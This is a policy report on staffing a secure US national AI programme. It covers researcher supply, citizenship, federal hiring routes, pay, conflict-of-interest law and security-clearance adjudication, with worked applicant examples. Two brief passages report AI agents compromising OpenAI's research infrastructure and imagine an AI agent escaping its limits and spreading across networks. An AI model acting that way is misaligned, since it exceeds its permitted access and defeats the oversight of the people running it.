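So far, automation has not made frontier companies smaller. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold while agents took over most of its coding, and the company used the extra capacity to do more. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, found that Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain because METR did not run a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

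The table starts from a 2026 headcount, which already reflects much of the labour that agents save, so a programme without the best agents would need more people. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, a programme that loses its agents would need about two-thirds more people, or roughly 2,500 to 4,200 researchers and engineers instead of the 1,500 to 2,500 in the table. The evidence is only an opinion survey at a company that sells agents, but it suggests that a secure site should have strong models running inside it from the start.

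Agents also change who can reach secrets. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peaks. Someone who directs that much work can see more of a project than someone who writes one component by hand, which makes it harder to limit each person to a small part. Job titles also become a less reliable guide to access. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work business staff did with its coding agent.

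The programme would need security staff who can monitor AI agents as well as people. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which vetting employees would not have prevented. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions.

### How many researchers there are

Few of the people a programme would want already work for the government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* looked at who could help in a national security crisis involving AI. It found some capable federal teams, but they were often small and overstretched. Most of the relevant experts worked in companies, universities and other organisations outside government.

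The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 40,000 computer and information research scientists in the United States in 2024. They work in every field of computing, and most have never worked on a frontier model. If a third of Anthropic's employees do research or closely related engineering, it has nearly 1,800 such staff. Five similar companies would have about 9,000, so the national pool of people with frontier experience is probably between 5,000 and 10,000. This is a guess based on one company's headcount, and the number with rare skills, such as running the largest training runs, must be much smaller.

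The pool cannot grow quickly because training a research scientist takes years. Oschinski, Feldgoise and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, report that employment of computer research scientists grew by 73% between 2015 and 2019 while their average wage rose by 27%, four times the national rate. They take this as evidence of a lasting shortage. Those figures predate the current boom, which has drawn many more people into the field but also greatly increased demand.

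### Birthplace, education and citizenship

About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Just Security cites this figure but doesn't explain how CSET decided who counted as leading.

MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used a different measure. Its Global AI Talent Tracker covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and assigns each a country of origin by where they took their first degree. Just Security reports that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had first degrees from China, up from 29% five years earlier. The tracker's edition based on NeurIPS 2022 also has a figure of 38%, but for leading researchers at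 American institutions, another 37% of whom had American first degrees. The two results may have been confused, and the one for American institutions is more useful for estimating whom a US programme could hire.

Researchers from China have tended to stay in the United States. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, followed up 100 leading researchers with Chinese first degrees who had been at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still were. Similarly, 87% of international students who completed computer science doctorates in the United States in 2017 intended to stay, according to Oschinski and colleagues.

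None of these studies shows how many researchers could hold a clearance. Only US citizens are eligible for a normal one, wherever they were born or educated. An engineer born in Shanghai who has become a US citizen is eligible, but a Canadian with permanent residence who has spent her whole career at Stanford is not. Non-citizens can get limited access in special cases, but this is not a clearance.

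The one figure Oschinski and colleagues give on citizenship is that foreign nationals earned more than half of American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2015 and 2017. Some of those graduates have since become citizens, but naturalisation usually requires five years of permanent residence, and applicants from India and China can wait many years to become permanent residents. AI companies also employ many recent graduates, who have had less time to become citizens.

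CSET's figure implies a rough lower limit of 30% for the share of leading researchers who are US citizens. If 70% were born or educated abroad, the other 30% were born and educated in the United States, and almost all of them are citizens by birth. The true share must be higher, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The total would reach 60% if three in seven of that group were citizens, which is a generous assumption for a young workforce.

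### Willingness to work for the government

The surveys of AI professionals' attitudes to defense work are old. In 2019, Aiken, Kagan and Page asked 160 AI professionals in the United States how they felt about working on projects funded by the Department of Defense, and CSET published the results in 2020. Nearly four in ten felt positive, about as many were neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Support was higher for projects with humanitarian uses.

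In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents had little trust in national militaries, and most opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They objected less to other military work, particularly logistics. A programme's purpose could therefore greatly affect recruitment, and researchers might want to know how the government intended to use a model before agreeing to help build it.

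Neither survey asked whether people would join a secret national programme. Someone willing to work on a defence contract from an office in San Francisco might refuse to move to a guarded site, to stop publishing or to accept government pay. Attitudes may also have changed since 2019, when far fewer researchers expected AI to become a central issue in national security.

### From 1,000 researchers to a cleared team

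A simple calculation combines these limits. It starts with 1,000 researchers the programme would like to hire and multiplies by the share who are citizens, the share of those citizens who are willing to join, and the share of those willing citizens who are likely to get a clearance.

| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Citizens | 30%, leaving 300 | 60%, leaving 600 | Low case inferred from CSET's figure, high case assumed |
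| Willing | 40%, leaving 120 | 75%, leaving 450 | Assumed, with the 2019 CSET survey as a guide |
| Likely to be cleared | 70%, leaving 84 | 90%, leaving 405 | Assumed |

The low case for willingness roughly matches the people who felt positive in the CSET survey, and the high case adds those who were neutral. The clearance shares rest on weaker evidence, because there are no published approval rates for AI researchers. The government approves most applicants overall, but many AI researchers have close relatives abroad, which can complicate vetting. The high case is probably too optimistic because it assumes that 90% of applicants succeed while including many naturalised citizens, who are more likely to have such relatives.

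Citizenship has the largest effect in both cases. If every researcher the programme wants were eligible regardless of citizenship, the low result would rise from 84 to 280 and the high result from 405 to 675. If every citizen among those researchers were willing to join, the results would be 210 and 540. If everyone who applied were cleared, they would be 120 and 450.

That order could change if the programme required people to leave their employers and move to a government site. If only 15% of citizens accepted those terms, the low case would leave about 30 people out of 1,000, and persuading researchers to come would matter more than changing the citizenship rule. This is a reason to let staff stay with their current employers where security allows.

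Filling all 500 to 1,000 research jobs in the earlier table with cleared people would be difficult. In the high case, the programme would need about 1,200 candidates to get 500 cleared researchers. In the low case, getting 1,000 would take nearly 12,000 candidates, more than the estimated number of people in the country with frontier experience. The programme could train people from neighbouring fields, as the Radiation Laboratory did with physicists who knew little about radar, but that would take time.

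The programme could also reduce the number of jobs that require clearance. If only 100 researchers needed clearance, it would need about 250 suitable candidates in the high case and 1,200 in the low case. The other researchers could do unclassified work or work under company screening, if managers could keep the most sensitive methods from them.

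## Hiring routes, pay and conflicts of interest

A researcher who can get a clearance also needs a legal route into the programme. The government can employ the researcher directly, borrow them from another organisation, or pay a contractor that employs them. Each option has its own rules on who is eligible, how long they may stay and what they may earn.

The most detailed study of these rules is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in November 2025 and which is also on the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) website. It covers surge hiring, or bringing in many outside experts at short notice for an emergency, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an AI agent that escapes its limits and spreads across networks.

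The researchers interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits. They then compared hiring rules on six points: whom an agency can hire, how it hires them, how long that takes, who pays, what work the recruits may do, and which conflict-of-interest rules apply. They considered only US citizens and only routes that skip or shorten the usual competition for federal jobs. They assumed that experts would serve for days, weeks or perhaps a few months and then return to their normal employers.

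Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months, according to the study. That figure is less reliable than it seems, because it comes mainly from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on federal employment, and describes personnel loans. For Schedule A, another of the routes, the study's comparison lists "weeks or months", and its researchers thought that one Schedule A rule might allow hiring within days in a crisis. These are all estimates for federal hiring in general, not for AI researchers.

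A delay of several months could be disastrous during a cyberattack, but in a programme lasting years it would be a nuisance that managers could plan around. Limits on length of service would matter more in such a programme, because some of the routes best suited to an emergency would make a researcher leave just as the work was becoming productive.

### The six routes

| Route | Who is eligible | How long they may serve | Who pays | Time to hire | Main weakness for a long programme |
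|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days there | Two years, extendable to four | Agency, lender or both, by negotiation | Usually 3–6 months, up to a year | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise | Two years full-time, no limit if occasional | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | No reliable average, internal reviews cause delay | May not do regular employees' work |
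| Schedule A appointment | Varies, but most of the relevant rules allow company staff | From 60 days a year to four years | Agency, on the federal scale | Weeks to months | Short limits or low pay |
| Special government employee status | People whom an agency has hired for temporary work | 130 days in any 365 | Agency, outside employer or both | Depends on the hiring route | Half-time at most |
| Contractor | Anyone the contractor employs | Length of the contract | Government pays the company | Weeks to two months under an existing contract, sometimes up to two years to choose a new supplier | Staff cannot take government decisions |
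| Contractor-run national laboratory | Anyone the laboratory hires | No fixed limit | Operator, which the government reimburses | No comparable figure | Existing pay scales and remote sites |

Personnel loans are attractive because they can cost the government nothing: the lender may keep paying the salary, and a charitable foundation may cover it. The law bars for-profit companies from lending staff, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which combine profit with a stated social purpose. A programme could therefore borrow an evaluator from METR or an academic, but not most of the people who have managed the largest training runs. The lender can recall its employee at any time, and after four continuous years the employee must return to the lender for at least twelve months.

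Expert and consultant appointments have no such exclusion, but appointees may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in for missing staff. An agency with no AI researchers could argue that its regular employees don't yet do this work. That argument would weaken as the agency built up a permanent team, so this route suits a programme's first year better than its later years.

Schedule A is a list of exceptions to competitive federal hiring. One covers any critical hiring need, but only for 30 days, renewable once for another 30. Another lets university faculty work up to 130 days a year. A third covers exchange schemes with industry and allows up to four years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can add new exceptions without Congress, and the surge study recommends one for AI security experts if Congress doesn't pass a new hiring law. An exception that allowed terms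 of several years would probably be the quickest legal fix for a national programme, though recruits would still be on federal pay.

An agency can give special government employee status to someone it has hired by another route. The status relaxes some ethics rules for people who will work no more than 130 days in a year. A year has about 260 weekdays, so the programme would need two such people for every full-time job. To fill 1,000 research jobs this way, it would have to find 2,000 researchers, and twice as many people would know its secrets.

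Contracting is slow to begin but can move quickly afterwards. An agency can sign an open-ended contract with several suppliers and order work as it needs it. Experts told the study's researchers that each order takes weeks, or at most a month or two. A few agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, can also use "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most procurement rules. The researchers doubted that these would help in an emergency, because they are meant for research and prototypes, not for bringing in staff. That objection applies much less to a national AI programme, whose purpose is research.

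Contractors may not perform "inherently governmental" functions, such as exercising discretion on the government's behalf, and they may not direct federal employees. Agencies also need enough expertise of their own to judge a contractor's advice, so a programme could contract out most of its research but would still need some government scientists to make those judgments.

The contractor-run national laboratories often employ scientists for a whole career, and a higher proportion of their staff already hold clearances. A programme could expand one faster than found a new agency, but it would have to persuade AI researchers to move nearby or let the laboratory open an office where they live.

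### Federal pay and company pay

Most federal professionals are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with additions for expensive areas. In 2025 the law capped these salaries at $195,200, even in San Francisco. The ceiling for experts and consultants is lower, about $163,000, because it excludes the local additions.

Frontier companies pay far more, much of it in shares. According to Ingham, staff at OpenAI's British arm cost the company an average of £2.3 million (about $3 million) each in 2025. The Wall Street Journal put share-based pay across OpenAI at about $1.5 million per employee in the same year. A rising company valuation and a few very large awards can push up these averages, so a typical engineer may receive much less. An engineer who cost a third of the British average would still cost five times as much as the best-paid person on the General Schedule.

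| Pay limit or average | Amount per person per year |
|---|---|
| Expert or consultant, federal ceiling, 2025 | About $163,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, highest advertised technical salary, 2025 | £145,000 (about $190,000) |
| General Schedule ceiling, 2025 | $195,200 |
| Critical federal post, usual ceiling, 2025 | $250,600 |
| Contractor employee, limit on government reimbursement, 2025 | About $671,000 |
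| OpenAI's British arm, average staff cost, 2025 | £2.3 million (about $3 million) |

Congress has allowed some exceptions to the federal pay ceilings. With OPM's approval, an agency can normally pay someone in a critical post up to the official rate for a cabinet secretary. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, can pay a handful of people one and a half times that, or about $376,000 on the 2025 scale. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to recruit AI experts faster by using their existing special hiring and pay authorities, with whatever money Congress provides.

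Contractor-run laboratories are not bound by the General Schedule because their scientists are not federal employees. The operator sets salaries within limits that the Department of Energy oversees, and the government reimburses them as a cost of the contract. A separate law caps the reimbursement for each employee, but agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, and an operator can pay more from its own funds. Most laboratory scientists earn well below the cap. Paying AI recruits several times as much as physicists at the same laboratory would be legal, but it could cause a lot of resentment.

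A company on a fixed-price contract for a commercial service has even more freedom. The government pays for the service and usually has no say over what the company pays its engineers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, employs its researchers as civil servants rather than contractors and pays them a "technical talent allowance" on top of the salary for their grade. At the highest level it advertised in 2025, the allowance made up more than half of the £145,000 total. That total is roughly what a senior American official earns, yet the institute has hired people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Relatively low pay therefore doesn't rule out good recruits, but the institute evaluates models and does not build them, so it needs far fewer people than a national programme would and can rely on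 those who care most about its mission.

A national programme could probably afford competitive salaries for hundreds of specialists, although the surge study describes them as prohibitively expensive for federal budgets. Even at $3 million each, 500 to 1,000 researchers would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year, while a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions. The study's other objection, that the pay ceilings probably make such salaries impossible, is stronger. Congress would have to let the government pay engineers several times the president's salary of $400,000.

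### An engineer with unvested shares

Hiring AI researchers raises conflicts of interest as well as pay problems, because many own a stake in companies that the programme would buy from, regulate or compete with. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year at a frontier company and owns $1 million of its shares outright. She also has another $1 million of unvested shares, which will become hers in stages over the next two years if she stays.

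If she resigns to become a regular federal employee, she will normally lose the unvested shares. She would also earn about $410,000 less in salary over two years at the 2025 General Schedule ceiling. In total, she would give up roughly $1.4 million before tax, not counting any new shares the company might have awarded her.

The shares she already owns are a separate problem. A criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars federal employees from taking a substantial personal part in a particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. The engineer could probably write training code for a government model, but she could not help choose between her old company and a rival for a contract, or test her old company's model if the result would decide whether the government bought it. In a programme that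 depended on four or five companies, a senior engineer would often face such decisions.

She could sell her shares to remove the conflict. If the company is private, she may have to wait until it next allows staff to sell. Regular employees whom the government requires to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in Treasury bonds or diversified funds.

Her company might offer to help by letting her unvested shares vest early. That could break section 209, another criminal law, which forbids outsiders to pay federal employees for their government work. She could instead take leave from the company and keep the unvested shares. But the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules, sees a potential conflict as soon as a company grants shares, even before they vest. While on leave, she would also still have an outside employer whose interests section 208 treats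 as her own.

Special government employee status would solve the pay problem. Section 209 doesn't apply to people with that status, so she could keep her company salary and her shares could keep vesting. But she could work for the government only 130 days a year, and section 208 would still apply. An agency can grant a waiver in an individual case, but an official might struggle to argue that $2 million in shares was too little to influence her. The agency could also keep her away from certain files and meetings, which the surge study suggests as an extra safeguard, but she would become less useful as the restrictions increased.

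If her company took a contract and assigned her to the programme, she would lose nothing, because her shares would vest as before. The personal conflict rules for federal employees generally do not cover contractor staff, so the government would instead have to monitor the company, which could use inside knowledge to win later contracts or steer the programme towards its own products.

An engineer who returns to industry could also face restrictions on her work. Former federal employees can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology interprets this rule cautiously and warns its staff that they may be unable to work on the same matter when they come back. A company that took the same view might keep the engineer off its government work for years.

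### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the government's main current attempt to recruit individual technologists. It offers one- or two-year posts, mostly to people early in their careers, and the agencies they join pay their salaries. ClearanceJobs' *200k salaries and national impact* (2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among 29 initial partner companies. Most recruits were to earn between about $130,000 and $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The government had lost more than 300,000 employees over the course of 2025.

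Its target was large by the standards of earlier schemes. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares the planned 1,000 recruits with about 250 recruited in a year under the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge and 70 in the 2024 intake of the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship.

OPM originally wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, but it began offering candidates to agencies only around April. By late May it had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work, and the first manager recruited from industry had yet to arrive (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026). About 60 were at work in June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said it had about 500 Tech Force engineers (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

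That is about half the target, nearly eight months after the deadline, but twice what the AI Talent Surge achieved in a year. *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor now hopes to reach 1,000 by the end of 2026. Roughly 90 people a month started work between June and November. At that rate, the scheme would reach 1,000 in spring 2027.

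Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, said in June that new recruits take a long time to start even after Tech Force has found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the federal hiring preference for veterans had made recruitment difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

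OPM has responded by widening the effort. In August it told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, and set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least a third of outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The Pentagon already had its own branch of the scheme by June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor plans more branches for individual departments, according to Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*.

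For a national AI programme, the type of recruit may matter more than the number. Tech Force engineers mostly modernise government systems, and OPM is now also looking for people to defend them against AI-assisted attacks. Both groups could help with a programme's software and security. But Tech Force favours junior staff, whose work AI agents can most easily do, and its pay is unlikely to attract many of the senior researchers who would be hardest to find.

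### Reserves of outside experts

A reserve would let experts keep their normal jobs until the government needed them. The surge study proposes a National AI Reserve Corps that would recruit people from companies, universities and non-profits, get their clearances in advance and train them alongside government teams. In a crisis they would serve as special government employees, with the kind of job protection military reservists have. Congress could let them earn more than normal federal rates, and their employers could make up some or all of the difference.

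The study leaves open which agency should run the corps. The Department of Energy has scientific expertise and long experience working with outsiders, but emergencies are not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security has emergency powers but a poor reputation among some of the people it would need to recruit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has a capable but small AI centre. A White House office would have prestige, but might not survive a change of president.

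Employers could undermine any of these versions by withholding staff. A company whose model had caused the emergency would want to keep its best engineers, and the study found that universities hesitate to release academics even in ordinary times.

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders something similar. It gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, so OPM only had to make a start by then. The memorandum sets no size, pay rate or job protection for the reserve, and public reports up to early December mention no recruits.

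A reserve could not staff a laboratory, because its members would spend most of the year working for someone else. It could still give a national programme a list of vetted people who had shown some willingness to serve. If the programme began suddenly, its managers could call them first.

### Hiring individuals or contracting teams

Recruiting people one at a time gives the government the most control. It can choose the best researchers from rival companies, put them in one group and own what they produce. Their careers would no longer depend on a company that profits from the programme's decisions. However, nearly every obstacle applies at once: federal pay, lost shares, conflict rules and slow hiring.

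Contracting a whole team removes most of those obstacles for the researchers. They keep their pay, shares, managers and colleagues, much as Tennessee Eastman staff did when their company took over a plant at Oak Ridge. More of them would probably agree to take part.

This would make the government dependent on the company. A contractor might hold back its best methods to protect its commercial business, or refuse to work alongside a competitor's staff. The government could end up with several separate teams solving the same problems, instead of the single concentrated effort that supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI have in mind. It could also lose an entire team at once in a dispute over how the military used a model. NSPM-11 makes such a loss more likely because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions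 for up to a year.

Contracting looks like the better way to get most of the researchers. Government pay and rules on share ownership deter the people a programme would most want, and neither Tech Force nor the reserve has yet shown that the government can recruit them individually in large numbers. A smaller group, probably between several dozen and about a hundred, should still be government employees, with special pay and no shares in the contractors. They would choose the research goals, test the models and decide which company got the next contract. Personnel loans from universities and non-profits could supply some of the evaluators, provided the programme replaced them before their four years ran out.

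## How a security clearance is decided

Hiring a whole team through a contractor lets researchers keep their employer, but the government still clears each person individually. Civil servants and laboratory scientists go through much the same process. One example is an engineer with a conditional job offer from a contractor to write training code that the government has classified as Top Secret.

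### From job offer to access

The contractor first has to sponsor the engineer by showing that her job requires access. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, says agencies set the level of vetting by how much harm someone in the job could do. Someone in a "noncritical-sensitive" job could do serious damage to national security. In a "critical-sensitive" job the damage could be exceptionally grave, and in a "special-sensitive" job it could be beyond estimate. If the contractor loses the work or withdraws its offer, the process ends, even if her record is good.

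Her employer's security office then sends her a questionnaire, which she normally completes online, according to RAND's guide for applicants. Most new applicants still fill in Standard Form 86, which asks about homes, jobs, education, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, finances, police records and the past seven years of drug use. She also gives her fingerprints. Investigators send a case back if the form is incomplete, the fingerprints are missing or the sponsor has requested the wrong level of investigation. They sent back 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026, and these took an average of 12.5 days to correct, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

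DCSA carries out the background investigation, as it does for 95% of federal cases (DCSA, *Personnel Vetting*). Its staff compare the engineer's answers with criminal, credit, employment and university records. Because the job is Top Secret, an investigator also interviews her and talks to people who know her, such as colleagues and neighbours. The agency has begun to use AI for small steps in this work and passes the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). She may be able to start work on an interim clearance in the meantime. If she refuses to cooperate, she will normally lose her chance of a clearance.

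A trained adjudicator reads the investigator's report and grants or refuses eligibility. For a defence contractor's staff, the adjudicator, like the investigator, usually works at DCSA, which makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The adjudicator can approve an applicant with a warning that she may lose the clearance if she repeats some past conduct, or on conditions such as extra monitoring. Some agencies, mainly in intelligence and law enforcement, also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination.

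A cleared employee can open a classified file only after a security officer has briefed her on the rules, she has signed the non-disclosure agreement, and the manager responsible for the information has confirmed her need to know. Automated record checks continue for as long as she keeps the clearance.

### Investigation tiers and Trusted Workforce 2.0

Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, is changing how the government investigates applicants. It replaces five levels of investigation, called tiers, with three. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials that includes Clayton and Kupor, runs the reform.

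| Job or access | Old tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk job with no national security role | 1 | Low |
| Moderate-risk "public trust" job | 2 | Moderate |
| Confidential, Secret or L | 3 | Moderate |
| High-risk "public trust" job | 4 | High |
| Top Secret, Q or compartmented intelligence | 5 | High |

Public trust jobs involve no secrets, but someone who abused one could do the public serious harm, for example by misusing tax records. A researcher who moved from a high-risk public trust job to a Top Secret one needed a different investigation under the old system, but under the new one the first investigation should cover both. A national AI programme could therefore start new researchers on unclassified work in high-risk posts and move them to secret projects later.

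The change is far from complete. The government finished the core policies in July 2024, according to Congress's auditing arm (GAO, 2025). In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards. Every other investigating agency has until September 2027, so applicants in late 2026 may still be investigated under the old tiers.

DCSA began using a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire in April. Its questions are simpler, and it will eventually carry over answers from earlier forms. DCSA started with the updates that clearance holders submit every five years, and collected only about 300 forms in the first three months. The Council plans to use the questionnaire for all vetting by September 2027.

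Another service, eVetting, approves simple cases automatically. By mid-2026, 39 of the 68 target agencies were using it. It may not help AI researchers with relatives abroad or complicated finances much, because an adjudicator would still need to read their files.

### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators throughout the government follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The guidelines have been in force since June 2017 and cover thirteen areas.

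| Guideline | Typical concerns |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or violent overthrow |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, money or property abroad that could expose someone to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country's interests, or hiding a foreign passport |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Crimes, compulsive conduct or a risk of blackmail |
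| E. Personal conduct | Lying during vetting, breaking rules, leaking an employer's information |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts or taxes, fraud, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol | Drink-driving, drinking at work, ignoring treatment |
| H. Drugs | Illegal use, misuse of medicines, failed tests |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, even without a charge or conviction |
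| K. Handling protected information | Careless or deliberate disclosure, including of trade secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign organisations, or for anyone publishing on defence or protected technology |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access, copying or changes to a system |

Several guidelines cover a researcher's conduct at private companies. An engineer who took training code from one AI company to the next could raise concerns under Guidelines E, K and M, even though no government secrets were involved. By contrast, adjudicators are not allowed to count mental health counselling alone against an applicant.

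Each guideline explains the concern, then lists facts that may disqualify someone and facts that can outweigh the concern, called mitigating conditions. Common mitigating conditions are that the conduct happened long ago, that it was minor or that the person has dealt with its cause.

The adjudicator then judges the "whole person", using favourable as well as unfavourable information. Nine factors guide this judgement, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, the motive, the potential for blackmail and how likely the conduct is to happen again. A single drunken arrest at 19 should therefore count for much less than three in the past two years.

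The test still leans towards refusal, because "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security". Unlike a criminal court, which acquits if it has a reasonable doubt about guilt, an adjudicator with a reasonable doubt about an applicant should refuse the clearance, even if the person has done nothing wrong.

SEAD 4 allows an adjudicator to refuse someone a clearance over one issue, and the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs or is addicted to them. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, is therefore a little too reassuring when it takes the whole-person test to mean that no single issue is automatically disqualifying.

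The directive also allows exceptions. An agency can grant a clearance with conditions, such as restricted access or regular financial statements, if these would control a remaining risk. It can also waive a serious problem when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the security concern. Waivers could matter to a national AI programme because the ordinary mitigating conditions do not include how badly the government needs someone's skills.

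### A researcher with parents in China

Suppose an AI researcher was born in Hangzhou, came to the United States for her doctorate and became a citizen four years ago. Her parents, both retired schoolteachers, still live in Hangzhou. She calls them every week, visits once a year and sends them money. Some of her university friends work for Chinese AI companies. She has an American husband and a house in California.

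Naturalised citizens go through the same process as other Americans, as ClearanceJobs' *Naturalized citizens and personnel security clearances* notes, though they are more likely to have foreign ties to explain. Her main difficulty is Guideline B, foreign influence. The concern is that Chinese officials could threaten her parents, or offer them favours, to make her hand over secrets. The adjudicator does not need evidence that she or her parents have done anything wrong.

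The country where an applicant's foreign contacts live matters a great deal. SEAD 4 tells adjudicators to consider whether that country is known to target Americans for sensitive information, as China is. Weekly calls to parents in Canada would raise much less concern than weekly calls to parents in China.

Some of the mitigating conditions do little to help her. Weekly calls are not casual or infrequent contact, and her parents' retirement doesn't protect them from the Chinese state. Her best argument is that her ties to the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would put its interests first. Her marriage and house support this, but four years of citizenship is fairly short. She could also show that she has reported her foreign contacts fully and that her parents have never worked for the government in a sensitive role.

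The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, publishes its decisions with the applicants' names removed. Its Appeal Board has held that people with close relatives in a hostile country have a very heavy burden of persuasion. In the published decisions, some applicants with relatives in China have nevertheless won their cases, and others have lost. Living in the United States for a long time, owning property there and having American children tend to help an applicant, but having relatives in the Chinese government or armed forces tends to hurt.

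Guideline C, foreign preference, should cause her less trouble. Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself, and China withdraws its nationality from citizens who settle abroad and naturalise there. She could still create a problem by hiding an old Chinese passport or using it to enter the United States.

The rules on passports used to be stricter. In *ISCR Case No. 01-14369*, Heiny (2003) considered a man who was born in Iran, had served in its military and renewed his Iranian passport after becoming a US citizen. Although he had moved to the United States in 1984 and made only two short trips back, he surrendered the passport in June 2002 and gave up his Iranian citizenship. Since SEAD 4 took effect in 2017, clearance holders across the government have been allowed to keep foreign passports, with some limits on their use (ClearanceJobs, 2017).

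Her academic work could also count against her. Guideline L, on outside activities, covers paid or unpaid service to any foreign organisation, so an honorary post at a Chinese university would be a concern. Advising an American think tank that publishes on defence or protected technology could be one too. These problems are easier to solve than those raised by family ties, because she can give up the activity or ask a security office to review it.

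On these facts, she seems somewhat more likely to be refused a Top Secret clearance than to be granted one. Another ten years in the United States would improve her chances. If she had a brother at a Chinese military laboratory, she would probably be refused. An agency that badly wanted her could consider a waiver, or clear her with conditions that kept her away from the most sensitive methods.

Cases like hers would be common in AI because many leading researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. For those who have become citizens, even the low clearance rate of 70% used in the earlier estimate of a cleared team may be too high.

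### An engineer with recent cannabis use and large holdings

A second applicant was born in Ohio and works for a frontier AI company in San Francisco. He used cannabis most weekends, legally under California law, until he received a conditional job offer six weeks ago. He owns $6 million of his employer's shares and $900,000 in cryptocurrency, some of it on an exchange based abroad.

The applicant's wealth is not a problem if he can explain it. Guideline F covers affluence with no known legal source, because it could come from crime or espionage. Share award records, bank statements and tax returns should show how he acquired his shares. The source of his cryptocurrency may be harder to document, particularly if he bought it years ago on an exchange that has since closed.

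Tax is a bigger risk, because trading one cryptocurrency for another normally counts as a taxable sale in the United States and some owners have never reported such trades. Failure to file returns or pay tax is a concern under Guideline F, however rich the applicant is. He could mitigate the concern by correcting his returns and arranging to pay what he owes.

The account abroad also counts as a foreign financial interest under Guideline B. A small, routine holding is unlikely to give a foreign government influence over him, but he should declare it. Heavy borrowing against shares he can't easily sell could also be a problem, because a fall in their value could leave him unable to repay, and adjudicators worry about people who need money urgently.

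Cannabis is the main obstacle to his clearance. Federal law still prohibits recreational use, so it doesn't matter that California allows it. The Bond Amendment bars current users, with no waivers. It doesn't specify how many days must pass before a person stops being a current user, and SEAD 4 sets no minimum period of abstinence.

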